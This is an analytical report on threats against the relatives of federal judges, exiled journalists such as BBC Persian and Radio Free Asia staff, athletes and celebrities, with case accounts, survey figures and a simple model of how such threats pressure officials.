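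Bomb threats work in much the same way and can target relatives who live far from the official. In March 2025 Justice Amy Coney Barrett, whom Trump had appointed, joined a 5–4 decision against the administration's attempt to freeze foreign aid. The following weekend someone made a bomb threat against her sister in South Carolina, according to a Charleston police report cited by Parker and colleagues. A pizza arrived at Barrett's own house that weekend.

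The timing suggests a response to the ruling, but there is no public evidence that the same person was behind both. The sender's aim is even less clear. Barrett had already voted, so the threat could not change that decision, though she would keep hearing cases about the administration for years.

### How an accusation becomes a threat

A public accusation against a public figure's relative can lead to threats even if the accuser makes none. The accuser tells a large and angry audience that the relative exists and has done something wrong, and other people then make the threats.

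In a May 2025 investigation, Parker and colleagues found more than 600 posts since February targeting relatives of judges who had ruled against the Trump administration. The posts had more than 200 million views, and at least 70 of them called for a relative to face violence, retaliation or arrest. Parker and colleagues examined posts and comments on nearly a dozen platforms, including X and two far-right sites, Gateway Pundit and Patriots.win. They also read legal records and spoke to a dozen federal judges and half a dozen people involved in court security.

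At least 60 judges or appeals courts had slowed or blocked an administration policy by then, so the at least 11 judges whose families had faced threats or harassment were perhaps one in six of those who ruled against the administration. This fraction is very rough because both numbers are minimums and some of the 60 are courts with several judges.

A few people account for much of the total. About 370 of the posts vilified Judge James Boasberg and his daughter, and the 228 on X had more than 119 million views. Elon Musk, who owns X and was then leading Trump's effort to shrink the government, shared at least eight posts about judges' relatives, and these had more than 75 million views. The investigation is therefore strong evidence that a few families received a great deal of hostile attention, but weaker evidence about what happens to the relatives of an ordinary judge who rules against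 the government.

Within days of Boasberg's March 2025 order against deporting alleged members of a Venezuelan gang, Laura Loomer, a pro-Trump activist, posted his daughter's college graduation photo on X and accused her of helping gang members who were in the country illegally. The accusation was false but sounded plausible because the daughter worked for a nonprofit that partners with public defenders to provide social services to people facing low-level criminal charges, some of them immigrants.

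One of Loomer's followers replied, "Let's dox Boasberg and his daughter." Eleven days after Loomer's post, Musk shared the photo too and called the daughter's work "concerning". His post had 42 million views. Commenters demanded that the authorities arrest her and her father, or "deport the whole family".

The abuse picked up again after Boasberg's contempt ruling in April. A commenter on Gateway Pundit wrote that the judge's daughter should meet leaders of MS-13, a violent gang, and another wanted gallows for the family. The site's editor told Reuters that such comments were a tiny fraction of the total and that the company was removing the ones the reporters had found. The nonprofit removed information about the daughter from its website.

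Musk's word "concerning" is not a threat, and he may not have wanted anyone to hurt her. The people calling for gallows had small audiences and might never have heard of her without the larger accounts. Responsibility is hard to assign because the person with the most reach said the mildest thing.

A public accusation is also easy to make because the accuser doesn't need the relative's address, only a name, an employer and a photo, which are often all on a workplace's website. The accuser can gain followers by posting under their own name, whereas a stranger who sends a pizza tries to stay anonymous.

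### When a question about a relative is fair

Judges' relatives can create conflicts of interest, and the public is entitled to ask about them. Federal law requires a judge to withdraw if a close relative is a party or lawyer in the case, or if the judge knows that the relative has an interest the outcome could substantially affect. Close relatives include the judge's spouse, children, parents, siblings and some more distant relations. A judge must also withdraw whenever someone could reasonably question the judge's impartiality. A party can file a motion asking the judge to withdraw, and a higher court can review the decision.

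Mentioning a judge's family is not always intimidation. The accusations in the Reuters investigation were posed as questions about conflicts of interest, and some of them would have been worth asking if the facts had been right.

In February 2025, Judge John Bates ordered the government to restore public health websites it had taken down. The next day Musk shared posts with photos of Bates and his wife. The posts alleged that her charity received American foreign aid, which the administration wanted to cut, and that Bates therefore had a conflict of interest. A judge's spouse who depends on government money is a reasonable subject for reporting, but federal data showed that the charity, which helped Ethiopian orphans, had never received any. Even if it had, the case was about health websites, so the outcome would not obviously have affected the charity's funding.

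The accusation against McConnell failed for a similar reason. Loomer claimed that he had blocked a freeze on federal grants to protect his daughter's salary at the Education Department, but his daughter had left that job before Trump took office. Musk shared the claim with his 219 million followers without mentioning that she had left, and Loomer posted about the family nine more times over the following days.

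Boasberg's daughter did work for the organisation the accusers named, but they objected to her work without showing that she stood to gain from the deportation ruling, or that it would affect her or her employer in any other legally relevant way.

Scrutiny and intimidation differ partly in accuracy, but an honest reporter can get a fact wrong and a true accusation can still be cruel. What the accuser wants to happen also helps tell them apart. If a relative creates a conflict of interest for a judge, the remedy is for the judge to withdraw from the case, which doesn't require punishing the relative. A call to arrest or deport a judge's daughter has nothing to do with whether her father should hear a lawsuit.

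The amount of personal detail is another good indication. To assess a conflict of interest, a reader needs to know what the relative does and how the case might affect that work. A graduation photo or a home address doesn't help with this, but it does help strangers recognise or reach the person. It also matters whether the accuser checks the claim before publishing it and corrects it if it turns out to be false.

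Some cases are hard to judge by these tests. A newspaper might accurately report that a judge's husband has a financial stake in a lawsuit, leave out everything irrelevant, and still prompt many threats against him. The people making the threats would be to blame, and the newspaper would have been right to publish. Formal complaints can also be a problem. CBS News reported that McConnell has faced misconduct complaints from two members of Congress and a conservative legal group. A complaint at least lets the judge answer and goes to someone who can dismiss it, but an official could harass a judge by filing one after another.

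### The dispute over political rhetoric

Several of the targeted judges blame political leaders. McConnell told Rogin and Anderson of PBS in August 2026 that threats against judges increase when government leaders attack judges personally, and that people had doxxed his daughter and threatened his wife after such attacks. Salas told AP that politicians on both sides had used worrying language about judges, but that such language had reached a new peak under Trump. She has also criticised the Justice Department's leaders for not publicly promising to prosecute whoever is sending the pizzas.

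The White House told Parker and colleagues that judges were the ones overreaching, but that threats against judges were "unacceptable". Its spokesman Harrison Fields said nobody took security threats more seriously than Trump, who had survived two assassination attempts, and that the government would prosecute anyone who endangered Americans' safety. In June 2026 the White House answered similar criticism by saying the president "understands the dangers of political violence", according to CBS News' *Federal judges who've ruled against Trump administration denounce threats* (2026). The Justice Department has criticized judges, calling their public remarks about the administration evidence of a "descent into partisanship".

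In response, Fields condemned threats but did not address the judges' claim that Trump's language encourages them. A president can sincerely oppose violence and still make it more likely by calling judges "crooked" or "lunatic" to an audience of millions.

Republicans have their own examples. At a rally in 2020, Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, warned Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Neil Gorsuch that they would "pay the price" if they ruled in favour of abortion restrictions. Chief Justice Roberts rebuked him, and Schumer expressed regret the next day. In 2022, after someone leaked a draft of the court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected abortion rights, protesters gathered outside conservative justices' homes. Nicholas Roske, who now goes by Sophie, flew from California and arrived at Kavanaugh's house at 1 a.m. with a pistol, a knife and duct tape. Roske then called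 the police and was later sentenced to about eight years in prison.

Republicans recirculated Schumer's remark after Roske's arrest, but it was two years old by then, and the leaked draft is a much more obvious trigger. The same standard of evidence should apply to claims that Trump caused a particular threat.

Such evidence is hard to get, because a controversial ruling brings news coverage, political criticism and threats all at once. Serralta, whom Trump appointed, said that threats usually follow a decision "one way or another", because somebody always loses. When The Washington Times asked him whether political rhetoric and social media contributed, he said, "I absolutely do think so," but then talked only about people hiding behind online names. The available figures don't show which side is worse either, because the Marshals' table does not sort threats by politics, and Parker and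 colleagues looked only at judges who had ruled against Trump.

The case for blaming rhetoric is stronger when the target is a relative. People who are angry about a ruling can learn the judge's name from it, but not that the judge has a daughter or where she works. Someone else has to publicize that. In the Boasberg case, reporters could see that Loomer and Musk had done so and that commenters responded by demanding the daughter's arrest. This does not show that Trump's own criticism of judges had the same effect.

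Schmidt's experience in Philadelphia is the best evidence here about Trump's own influence, because Schmidt received threats both before and after the president named him and could compare them. But it is one man's account, and Trump's post named only Schmidt, not his children, whom someone else looked up. There is even less evidence about the pizzas, since nobody outside the investigation knows who sent the federal ones or which politician, if any, the senders had been listening to.

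## Relatives of journalists and celebrities

An exiled journalist's family usually knows who is behind the pressure, because police or intelligence officers from their own country question them and state their demands. Judges' families often don't know who sent an unordered pizza or a death threat. The families of athletes and other celebrities are in a similar position, since most of the people who threaten them are strangers online, many of whom have just lost a bet.

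### How coercion by proxy works

In coercion by proxy, a government tries to silence someone beyond its reach by punishing relatives who are within reach. *At Home and Abroad* (Adamson and Tsourapas, 2020), a paper for the democracy group Freedom House, defines the term slightly more broadly to include threats as well as punishments, and friends and colleagues as well as relatives.

The targeting of relatives starts when a journalist or critic moves abroad and keeps working. Their home government can no longer arrest them, and sending agents to attack them in London or Washington would be expensive and might cause a diplomatic crisis. But it can reach the parents, brothers and sisters who stayed behind. Officials first have to find out who the relatives are and where they live. This is easy for a state that watches its population closely, and the exile's social media posts and calls home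 make it easier.

Officers visit a journalist's relative, or summon them for questioning, and tell them why. The explanation matters because the journalist has to hear about the pressure and know what to stop doing. The relative often has to deliver the message. Police in Tajikistan told the father of Humayra Bakhtiyar, a journalist living in Europe, to persuade her to come home or lose his job as a schoolteacher. They said he had "no moral right to teach children" if he couldn't raise his own daughter properly.

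If the journalist keeps working, officials can confiscate relatives' passports, ban them from travelling, or have them fired or jailed. Some governments also make relatives denounce the family member in exile. *Going after the family*, a study based on 246 interviews with Syrian, Iranian, Egyptian and Libyan activists abroad, reports that Iranian authorities pressured the husband of Shirin Ebadi, a human rights lawyer and Nobel laureate, to "confess" on national television that she was involved in a Western conspiracy.

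Governments sometimes threaten relatives to recruit informants rather than to silence critics. In 2014 Chinese police made a man in Xinjiang phone his brother, a factory worker in the Netherlands. They took over the call and threatened to take the man away unless his brother informed on other Uyghurs there. In other cases the government seems to want revenge as much as anything else. Egyptian authorities arrested the brother of the activist Wael Ghonim a few days after Ghonim refused an embassy request to "go silent or work with them".

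Adamson and Tsourapas call the method "low cost" because the government acts only on its own territory and usually attracts little attention abroad. It also rarely appears in statistics. Freedom House counted 608 assaults, assassinations, detentions and forced returns of emigrants between 2014 and 2020. Such a count leaves out a mother whom police question at home in Tehran, because she has not emigrated. The interviews are better evidence, since activists from all four countries described the punishment of relatives as a common worry. But the researchers spoke only to activists, so the interviews can't show what share of all exiles' families the authorities have approached.

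### Iran and the BBC's Persian service

BBC Persian broadcasts from London to about 30 million people a week, and Iranian authorities have pressured its journalists' families for years. By 2021, the BBC was describing a campaign that had lasted more than a decade and included death threats and frozen assets, according to Al-Monitor's *BBC calls for Iran to stop 'campaign of harassment' against staff* (2021).

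*Going after the family* includes the account of an editor at a foreign Persian-language station. He said the authorities arrested his father in 2009, partly to lure the editor to Turkey or Dubai, where agents might kidnap him. He let them know that they could contact him directly and say what they wanted, but they never did. They also took his mother and brother, and insisted that he stop working.

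In an internal BBC survey in 2017, 85 journalists, more than half of the Persian service's staff, said that Iranian authorities had interrogated their relatives because of their reporting. The authorities held one journalist's sister in solitary confinement for 17 days to force the journalist to submit to an interrogation over Skype.

The pressure increased again in 2025. That June, the BBC (2025) described a surge in interrogations, travel bans and passport confiscations over the preceding months. Rozita Lotfi, head of its Persian service, said in OCCRP's *Tell him to Stop* that officials had detained relatives returning from trips abroad and used them as messengers, telling some to pass on a demand that the journalist quit and come back to Iran.

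One journalist's father learned in detention that the security forces knew his child's home address, phone number and exact seat in the newsroom, according to Briefly's *BBC Persian journalists say Iran monitoring them and targeting their families*. This seems to threaten both the father in custody and the journalist, whom Iranian agents could apparently find in London.

The Iranian government justified its sanctions on the BBC by accusing it of "supporting terrorism" and "inciting unrest", according to the Free Speech Union, a British campaign group. Even if these accusations against the broadcaster were true, they would not explain why security officers questioned the seriously ill father of Negin Shiraghaei, a former BBC presenter.

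The Persian service is still on the air, so the campaign has not achieved its largest aim, but the staff have suffered. In a more recent internal survey, nearly 70% of them said they had lost one or both parents without being able to say goodbye, because they could not safely go back.

Iranian authorities also target the relatives of people who are not journalists. In April 2026, opposition figures in exile told reporters that the government was detaining their relatives and threatening to seize property, according to the Associated Press' *Outspoken Iranians overseas say their loved ones are being detained back home* (2026).

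### China and Radio Free Asia's Uyghur reporters

Radio Free Asia is a broadcaster funded by the US government. Its Uyghur-language reporters in Washington cover Xinjiang, the region of western China that is home to most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority. One of them, Shohret Hoshur, is a US citizen who broke several stories about unrest and repression there. Chinese authorities detained three of his brothers and sentenced one to five years in prison, according to the U.S. Agency for Global Media's *Shohret Hoshur’s family harassed*. Radio Free Asia's *The Families* describes arrests beginning in August 2014.

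Prosecutors brought anti-state charges against Hoshur's brothers, officially for their own conduct. Hoshur told the Committee to Protect Journalists that he would not back down (*Radio Free Asia reporter’s brothers in China face anti-state charges*).

Radio Free Asia's *Rights Groups Condemn China’s Detention of RFA Reporters’ Relatives* reports that by early 2018 the authorities had targeted more than two dozen relatives of Hoshur and of three colleagues. Most were related to one of those colleagues, Gulchehra Hoja, who learned that as many as 20 members of her family had disappeared. Another colleague, Mamatjan Juma, said the authorities were using his brother "as a kind of hostage to pressure me to quit", according to The Express Tribune's *US journalists fear China detained their families*.

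The numbers alone don't prove that the relatives were detained because of the reporters' work. China was detaining Uyghurs on an enormous scale by then, and a large Uyghur family might have lost several members regardless of what its relatives in Washington did. The evidence is more direct for Hoja's brother, because officials reportedly told the family that they had detained him over her job. This account comes from her employer, which had an interest in the case but was also the only organisation with good access to the families. Hoshur's case is also strong, because his brothers' troubles began about three years before the mass detentions.

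The two brothers of Eset Sulaiman, an editor at the same service, went missing in 2018. Local officials first admitted to detaining them in March 2021, after Radio Free Asia made calls seeking interviews, but refused to say where they were because it was a "state secret", according to VOA's *How China Uses Family Members to Pressure Uyghur Journalists* (2021). The secrecy may have worked better as punishment than as a way to make a demand, since Sulaiman spent almost three years not knowing what had happened to his brothers.

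China denies doing any of this. Radio Free Asia's *Repression without borders* (2023) quotes a spokesman for its embassy in Washington as saying that China "firmly opposes the false narrative of 'transnational repression'", the usual term for governments' attempts to silence critics abroad. He also told China's accusers to abandon their "Cold War mentality". He did not discuss any particular reporter's family in that reply.

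### Hong Kong's prosecution of an activist's father

Hong Kong's case against Anna Kwok's father went through the courts, so the government's reasoning is easier to examine. Kwok used to run the Hong Kong Democracy Council, a campaign group in Washington. Hong Kong police want her for suspected conspiracy to collude with a foreign country to endanger national security, according to TVB News' *Father of national security law fugitive Anna Kwok sentenced to 8 months* (2026).

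Anna Kwok's father, who is in his late sixties, had bought an insurance policy for her when she was a child. He tried to withdraw about $11,000 from it, according to EU SEE's *Father of wanted activist Anna Kwok sentenced to eight months imprisonment* (2026). Hong Kong's own national security law, known as Article 23, makes it a crime to deal with money or other assets belonging to an "absconder", its term for certain wanted people who have left the city. Kwok's father pleaded not guilty, arguing that the policy was in his name and belonged to him. Prosecutors argued that it had automatically become his daughter's.

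The court convicted him on 11 February 2026 and two weeks later sentenced him to eight months in prison. The judge called the offence "serious" and cited the defendant's lack of remorse, according to the Human Rights Foundation (2026). He was the first relative of a wanted activist to go to prison under the law.

The authorities maintain that nobody, including a father, may move an absconder's money. Human Rights Watch's *Hong Kong conviction of activist's father a grim milestone* (2026) calls the conviction "cruel and unjust" and treats it as an escalation of China's campaign against critics abroad. A court can apply the rule correctly and still serve such a campaign, because relatives are the people most likely to share a policy or a bank account with someone who has fled, even though the ban applies to everyone. An old insurance policy worth $11,000 also seems unlikely to have posed much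 danger to national security.

Still, this case looks different from the Iranian ones. A person charged with handling an absconder's assets cannot get the charge dropped by passing on a message, and the offence does not depend on whether the daughter stops campaigning. The prosecution works better as a punishment and a warning to other exiles with parents still in the city than as a way to bargain with her.

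### What surveys of journalists found

Most journalists who receive threats against their families are not exiles, and the people threatening them are often anonymous. In a 2020 survey by UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists (*The Chilling*, UNESCO, 2021), 73% of the roughly 700 women journalists who answered had experienced online violence, and 13% had received threats of violence against people close to them, including children.

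*Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey for UN Women, the United Nations agency for women's rights, that was closely modelled on the earlier one. It had 641 respondents in 119 countries, according to Global Issues' *Abuse of women journalists made ‘easier and more damaging’ by AI* (2026), and this time they included activists and human rights defenders as well as journalists. Seventy per cent of the women had experienced online violence in their work.

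According to UN Türkiye, 42% of the journalists and media workers linked offline attacks or abuse to online violence, up from 20% in 2020. The share who censored themselves on social media rose by half, to 45%. Almost 22% censored themselves in their journalism, according to UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026).

These later figures cover abuse in general, so they don't show whether the 13% has gone up. The comparison over time is also unreliable, because the two surveys reached overlapping but different groups of women and, as with the interviews of judges, people who have suffered abuse have more reason to take part. A doubling of offline harm is probably too large for who answered to explain all of it, but the true increase could be much smaller.

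The surveys are more useful for showing how threats to relatives arise. A journalist interviewed for UN Women's *‘The goal is silence’* (2026) said that one person starts by trying to get others to join in attacking her. Insults come first, then violent messages, then her photo and address, and then pictures of her children and family. Parker and colleagues described a similar experience among judges' relatives. When threats escalate this way, it may be that no single person decided to target the family, and the journalist may have nobody she could satisfy by changing what she writes.

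### Athletes and angry gamblers

On 10 May 2025, Lance McCullers Jr., a pitcher for the Houston Astros, played badly against Cincinnati, and someone sent him death threats aimed at his two young daughters. Police traced the sender, who lived overseas. He apologised and said he had been drunk and had lost money betting on the game, according to the Associated Press (2025). Police brought no charges and did not name him. The team's owner paid for 24-hour security for the family.

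McCullers told the Associated Press that his five-year-old daughter had overheard her mother talking about the threats on the phone and asked him, "Who wants to hurt me?" (*Astros' McCullers hires security after death threats aimed at daughter*). The family of Boston pitcher Liam Hendriks received death threats online the same month.

BroBible's *MLB Players Lament How Sports Betting Has Impacted Relationship With Fans* reports that The Athletic asked 133 major league baseball players whether legal betting had changed how fans treated them or their teammates. About 78% said yes. The question did not mention families, so the figure does not measure threats against them, but some players brought them up. One relief pitcher said people had told him to send them the money they had lost or they would "find his family", according to BroBible's *Twins’ Head Of Security Says Threats Against Players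 And Their Families*.

Tennis has better numbers because its governing bodies pay a company to monitor abuse of more than 10,000 players and officials. The WTA (2026), which runs the women's tour, reported that the company analysed 1.2 million posts and comments from 2025 and classed about 12,000, or 1%, as abusive. Angry gamblers wrote 42% of the verified abuse and 59% of the most serious kind. The accounts that posted most often were significantly more likely to abuse players' families. Jessica Pegula, a top-ten player, has shared messages in which bettors wished illness and injury on her loved ones, according to *Five WTA players receive more than a quarter of all online abuse*.

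The monitoring covers only public posts on five platforms. Many of the threats that players describe arrive as private messages, so the true amount is probably higher.

#### Whether banning bettors would help

In September 2026, the five largest American sports leagues and their players' unions jointly asked gambling regulators in 35 states for a way to directly report bettors who threaten players and have them banned from betting (Purdum, 2026, *NFL, NBA, MLB, NHL, MLS urge action against threats from bettors*).

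The following month, Ohio's regulators imposed a similar ban on a man who had allegedly made violent threats against the manager of the Toronto Blue Jays during the World Series almost a year earlier, according to *Ohio bettor banned for alleged threats toward Jays manager Schneider* (Purdum, 2026).

Defector's *There's Always More Angry Problem Gamblers Where Those Came From* (2026) argues that bans don't solve the problem because the betting industry keeps producing new angry gamblers, and that the leagues and unions won't confront the industry because they share in its profits. But the baseball players' union has sought a stronger measure, asking the league to join it in lobbying for a ban on bets about an individual player's performance, which it links to harassment of players and their families. The league had rejected the idea as of August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

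The tennis figures partly support bans, because 9% of the abusive accounts produced 87% of the abuse that analysts rated "high concern". Removing a few hundred people could therefore substantially reduce this abuse. The WTA also reports that 89% of the accounts responsible for serious abuse in 2024 did not reappear in 2025, but someone who loses an account can open another under a new name. No American regulator could have banned the man who threatened McCullers's daughters from betting in his own country. Limiting bets on individual players would remove one reason to blame a particular pitcher, though a gambler who bet on the team could still blame him for a loss.

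### Ransom and the Guthrie case

Celebrities' relatives also face kidnapping for ransom. The 84-year-old mother of Savannah Guthrie, a presenter of NBC's *Today* programme, disappeared from her home near Tucson, Arizona, on 1 February 2026. Investigators believe someone abducted her and have video of an armed, masked person tampering with her doorbell camera. Nine months later they had not named a suspect, according to CNN's *Authorities rule out new ransom note as not credible* (2026).

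Someone claiming to be the kidnapper sent a local news outlet a message demanding a ransom in bitcoin by 9 February. According to ABC News' *Nancy Guthrie abduction* (2026), Guthrie and her siblings said in a video two days before the deadline that they would pay.

It is still uncertain who wrote the notes. In June, investigators thought that two of them, including one that said Nancy Guthrie had died, were probably from the abductor, according to CBS News' *Nancy Guthrie ransom notes likely came from abductor who said she died*. The FBI then clarified its position after conflicting reports (James, 2026, *Nancy Guthrie investigation takes another dramatic twist after FBI issues major update*). At least one demand was fake, and a California man pleaded guilty in July to charges over it.

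The sender asked for money. Someone trying to intimidate a television journalist would more likely tell her to drop a story or leave the programme. The motive therefore appears to be ransom, but without a suspect nobody can rule out another. Guthrie's fame made the case harder to handle, because the demand was national news and impostors could send demands of their own.

### How the two groups differ

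A government that threatens an exile's parents can use its police, prisons and address records to keep up the pressure for a decade, as Iran has done with BBC Persian. The man who threatened McCullers's children had a grudge but no such resources, and he apologised when the police found him. Such people can still be dangerous, but few could sustain a campaign for years.

The demands differ too. An exiled journalist usually knows what the government wants and could comply by resigning, which makes continuing a painful decision. A pitcher can't comply with a gambler who is angry about last night's game. Even if the gambler demands repayment of a lost bet, paying would offer little safety, since it would encourage others.

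The biggest difference is whom the family can turn to. McCullers could call the Houston police, who identified the sender within about three weeks. A journalist's mother in Tehran would have to report the threat to the government that made it. Police in the journalist's new country can protect the journalist but not the relatives back home. AFP's *Diaspora journalists increasingly targeted by home countries* mentions Britain and Norway as countries that protect such journalists well. Better protection abroad may even give a government more reason to target the family, because the government has fewer ways to reach the journalist.

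Removing addresses from people-search sites would not help these families either, since the state already knows where they live. Publicity might help, but it is risky. McCullers could tell a national news agency what his daughter had asked him, but the BBC Persian journalist whose father heard about the newsroom seat would speak only anonymously, for fear of bringing more pressure on the family.

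## Why a threat to a relative carries weight, and whether it changes decisions

A judge who receives a threat against a daughter has to weigh the duty to rule correctly against a danger to someone else. A short formula makes this pressure easier to examine. Let D be the value the official places on ruling correctly. Let p be the chance, as the official sees it, that the sender will carry out the threat, and let H be the harm this would do. Finally, let w be the weight the official gives to harm to that relative. At a weight of 1, the official minds it exactly as much as the same harm to themselves. The official gives way when

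p × w × H > D

As an invented example, suppose ruling correctly is worth 30 to a judge, the threatened harm is 1,000, and the judge minds harm to their daughter twice as much as harm to themselves. A vague email might seem to have a 0.1% chance of leading to anything. The threat's weight is then 2 (0.1% × 1,000 × 2), so the judge ignores it. Then a message arrives with the daughter's address and a photo of her front door, and the judge's estimate rises to 2%. The weight is now 40, so the judge gives way, despite being 98% sure that the threat is empty. The same 2% threat against the judge personally would have a weight of only 20, which is not enough.

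Someone can be brave about their own safety and still give in to a threat against their child. Many people plausibly give a relative's safety more weight than their own. Judge Coughenour, for example, worried more for his wife than for himself.

The formula counts the whole danger to the relative, but the official should weigh only the danger that giving way would remove, which may be much less. Iranian officers who hold a journalist's father can release him if the journalist resigns. An anonymous crowd can't make a believable promise to end the danger, because nobody speaks for it and a different ruling might enrage a different crowd. If the judge's daughter faces the same 2% risk whatever the judge decides, the threat gives the judge no reason to change the ruling.

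Retaliation fits the formula less directly because it comes too late to affect the ruling it punishes. But it can raise p the next time that judge, or a colleague who has heard about it, has a similar case.

### Why an address makes a threat more believable

Dolly Gee, the chief federal trial judge in Los Angeles, has read aloud a threat whose sender claimed to know "where you work, where you live, and what you drive", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Recount Threats After Roberts Calls Out Rising Hostility* (2026). The sender promised to visit soon and said that day would be the worst of her life.

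Anyone can find out where a judge works, but knowing the home and the car makes a visit possible. This knowledge also suggests effort, and someone who has spent an evening researching a family seems more likely to act than someone who has typed one angry sentence. The sender of the message Gee read out only claimed to have such knowledge, while whoever sent pizzas to the homes of Judge Lasnik's two adult children showed that they knew the addresses.

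As addresses become easier to find, having one becomes weaker evidence of a stranger's determination. But the family still has reason to worry, because more of the people angry with the judge can now turn up.

People who send threats also benefit from violence they had nothing to do with. Thomson Reuters describes a panel at which judges reviewed recent attacks, including the killings of Judge John Roemer in his Wisconsin home and Judge Andrew Wilkinson in his Maryland driveway while his family was inside. Each killing makes the next anonymous message more believable, and whoever ordered pizzas in Daniel Anderl's name exploited this at little expense.

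Protection works mainly by lowering p, but only for the people it covers. In the example, guards might cut the risk to the judge from 2% to 0.5%, but the daughter in another city would still face 2%, so the threat against her would work as well as before. Guarding her too would lower the left side from 40 to 10, and the judge would not give in. Guarding only the official could encourage a calculating sender to target a relative instead, though the five home attacks described earlier showed no sign of this.

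Most new security money still goes to protecting the officials themselves. The Supreme Court's latest budget request includes $14 million for 84 more officers and support staff to protect its building and the justices, according to *Protection for the Justices, but What About the Rest of Us?* (Wegman, 2026). This may help relatives who live with a justice, but it would do little for those who live elsewhere, such as Justice Barrett's sister.

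Judges' confidence in their protection also affects p, the danger as they see it. Congress raised funding for judicial security from $750 million to $892 million in fiscal 2026, according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, a summary of the Brennan Center's research. But the Marshals belong to the Justice Department, which represents the government in many of the disputed cases, and the administration has moved some marshals to immigration enforcement. Most of the judges the Brennan Center interviewed worried that the executive branch could interfere with their protection. A judge who expects to lose protection after ruling against the government has a higher p, even if the fear is mistaken.

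### The theory of bribes and threats

Colombian drug cartels made judges and other officials choose between a bribe and a bullet, an offer known as "plata o plomo" (Spanish for "silver or lead"). *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models mathematically what happens when a group can both bribe and threaten officials, including how this affects who goes into public office.

In the model, an official earns a salary S. A pressure group wants a favour and makes a single offer, with a bribe b for agreeing and a punishment t for refusing. Granting the favour costs the official c, which covers a bad conscience and the risk of getting caught. The official agrees if

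S + b − c ≥ S − t

or, more simply, if b + t ≥ c. The group pays no more than it has to, so it sets the bribe at c − t. Every unit of threat saves it a unit of bribe. A threat is also cheap when it works, because the group only has to carry it out against those who refuse. Some officials will always refuse, so the group can't rely on enormous threats without paying for a lot of punishment, and it ends up using a mixture.

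Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an official's salary is 100 and the favour costs the official 30. A group that can only bribe has to pay 30, which leaves the official with 100. A group that can also threaten a punishment of 20 needs to pay only 10, because the official then ends up with 80 by either agreeing (100 + 10 − 30) or refusing (100 − 20). Either way, the official is 20 worse off than if the group had left them alone.

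This loss affects who applies for public office. In the model, people choose between public office and a private job that pays according to their ability, and the government hires the ablest applicant. Without threats, anyone who could earn up to 100 elsewhere applies. With threats, people who could earn between 80 and 100 do not apply, and the public gets a less able official. Dal Bó and colleagues also conclude that threats make corruption more common, since it becomes worthwhile for groups with less to gain, and that cheaper threats always lower the quality of officials. The government could raise salaries to compensate, but where threats are violent it might have to raise them a great deal.

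They count smear campaigns and abusive lawsuits as punishments alongside violence. They do not treat relatives separately, but their argument extends to them readily, because an unguarded relative is easier to threaten than an official with a security detail. A low risk of prosecution also makes threats easier. NYU School of Law reports that federal prosecutors rarely bring cases over threats, doxxing or swatting aimed at judges, although all of these can be federal crimes.

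The theory describes a cartel better than it describes most of the people who harass American judges. It assumes one organised group with a clear demand, and an official who is certain that refusal will be punished. Someone who sends a judge a pizza makes no demand, offers no bribe and probably won't do anything else. The theory's account of who applies for office is also crude. Many lawyers take a pay cut to become judges, so they must value something besides income, which could keep them applying when the model predicts they would stop.

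Threats can work very quickly when a group has the power to carry them out. In June 2002 the FARC, then Colombia's main guerrilla army, demanded the resignation of 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors and threatened them with kidnapping and assassination. Within two months it had killed two mayors and 222 of those threatened (48%) had resigned, according to Dal Bó and colleagues. A former guerrilla called the tactic "tremendously cheap and efficient". There is no comparison with mayors the FARC left alone, but ordinary turnover could hardly explain so many departures in two months.

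As far as the account shows, these threats were against the mayors themselves. The FARC was an army that had killed many people, so the chance that it would carry out a threat (p) was high, and mayors who resigned gave it what it had asked for. American judges are in a very different position, both in how likely a threat is to be carried out and in what their resignation would give the person making it.

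### What federal judges said in 2026

The most direct evidence on whether threats change rulings comes from two interview studies of American judges published in August 2026. *Threats to the Independence of the Federal Judiciary*, issued jointly by NYU's Rule of Law Lab and the Berkeley Judicial Institute, draws on public records and interviews with 34 serving judges between October 2025 and July 2026 (dates from California Courts Newsroom). It takes its categories from Chief Justice Roberts, who had listed violence, intimidation, disinformation and defiance of court orders as the main threats to judges' independence.

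One of these judges admitted considering a different ruling to avoid anger that might endanger the judge's family. The judge remembered being very afraid and agonising for nearly an hour, but kept to the decision the law required, ABC News reported. Amrit Singh, who led the study, would not say more about the judge or the case.

For about an hour, the left side of the formula came close to D. This is good evidence that fear for a family can enter into a judge's reasoning. The outcome tells us less about whether such fear changes decisions, because the judge apparently thought the law had a clear answer. The same fear might have changed the decision in a closer case.

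The Brennan Center's 35 sitting and retired judges came from 10 of the 12 regional circuits into which the federal appeals courts are divided, and were appointed by presidents from Jimmy Carter onwards. All thought the dangers were more serious than in the past. Inkstick reports that nearly every sitting judge said threats had not swayed their rulings, though many wondered whether this would last if the pressure kept growing.

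*Five Ways the Legal Community Can Protect Judges* (2026), a Checks & Balances newsletter article co-written by one of the study's researchers, reports that all 35 judges, rather than nearly every one, had resisted pressure to alter their rulings. The difference could be only wording, or one or two judges may have given a less definite answer, so "nearly every" is the safer claim.

In June 2026, federal appeals judge Nancy Abudu told a legal convention that threats had not intimidated judges into abandoning the law, according to The Law Reporters' *Threats Against Judges’ Families Are Undermining Trust and Confidence* (2026).

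### How much weight the interviews can bear

A judge who changed a ruling out of fear broke an oath and has strong reasons not to tell a researcher. Anonymity helps, but it doesn't remove the shame or the worry that somebody will identify the case. The judge who described that hour of doubt acted honourably in the end, and someone who gave in would have found their story much harder to tell.

Some judges may not know whether a threat changed their ruling. The law often allows several answers, for example on how long a sentence should be, how widely an order should apply or how soon to hold a hearing. In a close case D is small, because the judge has no strong view about which answer is right, so even a weak threat could change the ruling. The judge could then find a respectable legal reason for the safer choice and sincerely deny that fear influenced it. If threats do change rulings, they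 probably do so most often in close cases, where interviews are also least likely to reveal it.

Above the Law, a legal news site, describes the two reports as part of a coordinated push to get judges to talk about the job on the record. Judges who have been targeted have more reason to take part, so the interviews may overstate how common threats are. But judges who had given in to threats had less reason to take part, so the interviews probably understate how often threats work.

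The Brennan Center's group of 35 judges is also small. Even if they were a random sample and all truthfully said they had never changed a ruling because of a threat, the true share of judges who had done so could still be as high as about 8%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, more than 200 of the roughly 2,700 judges whom the Marshals protect would have changed a ruling.

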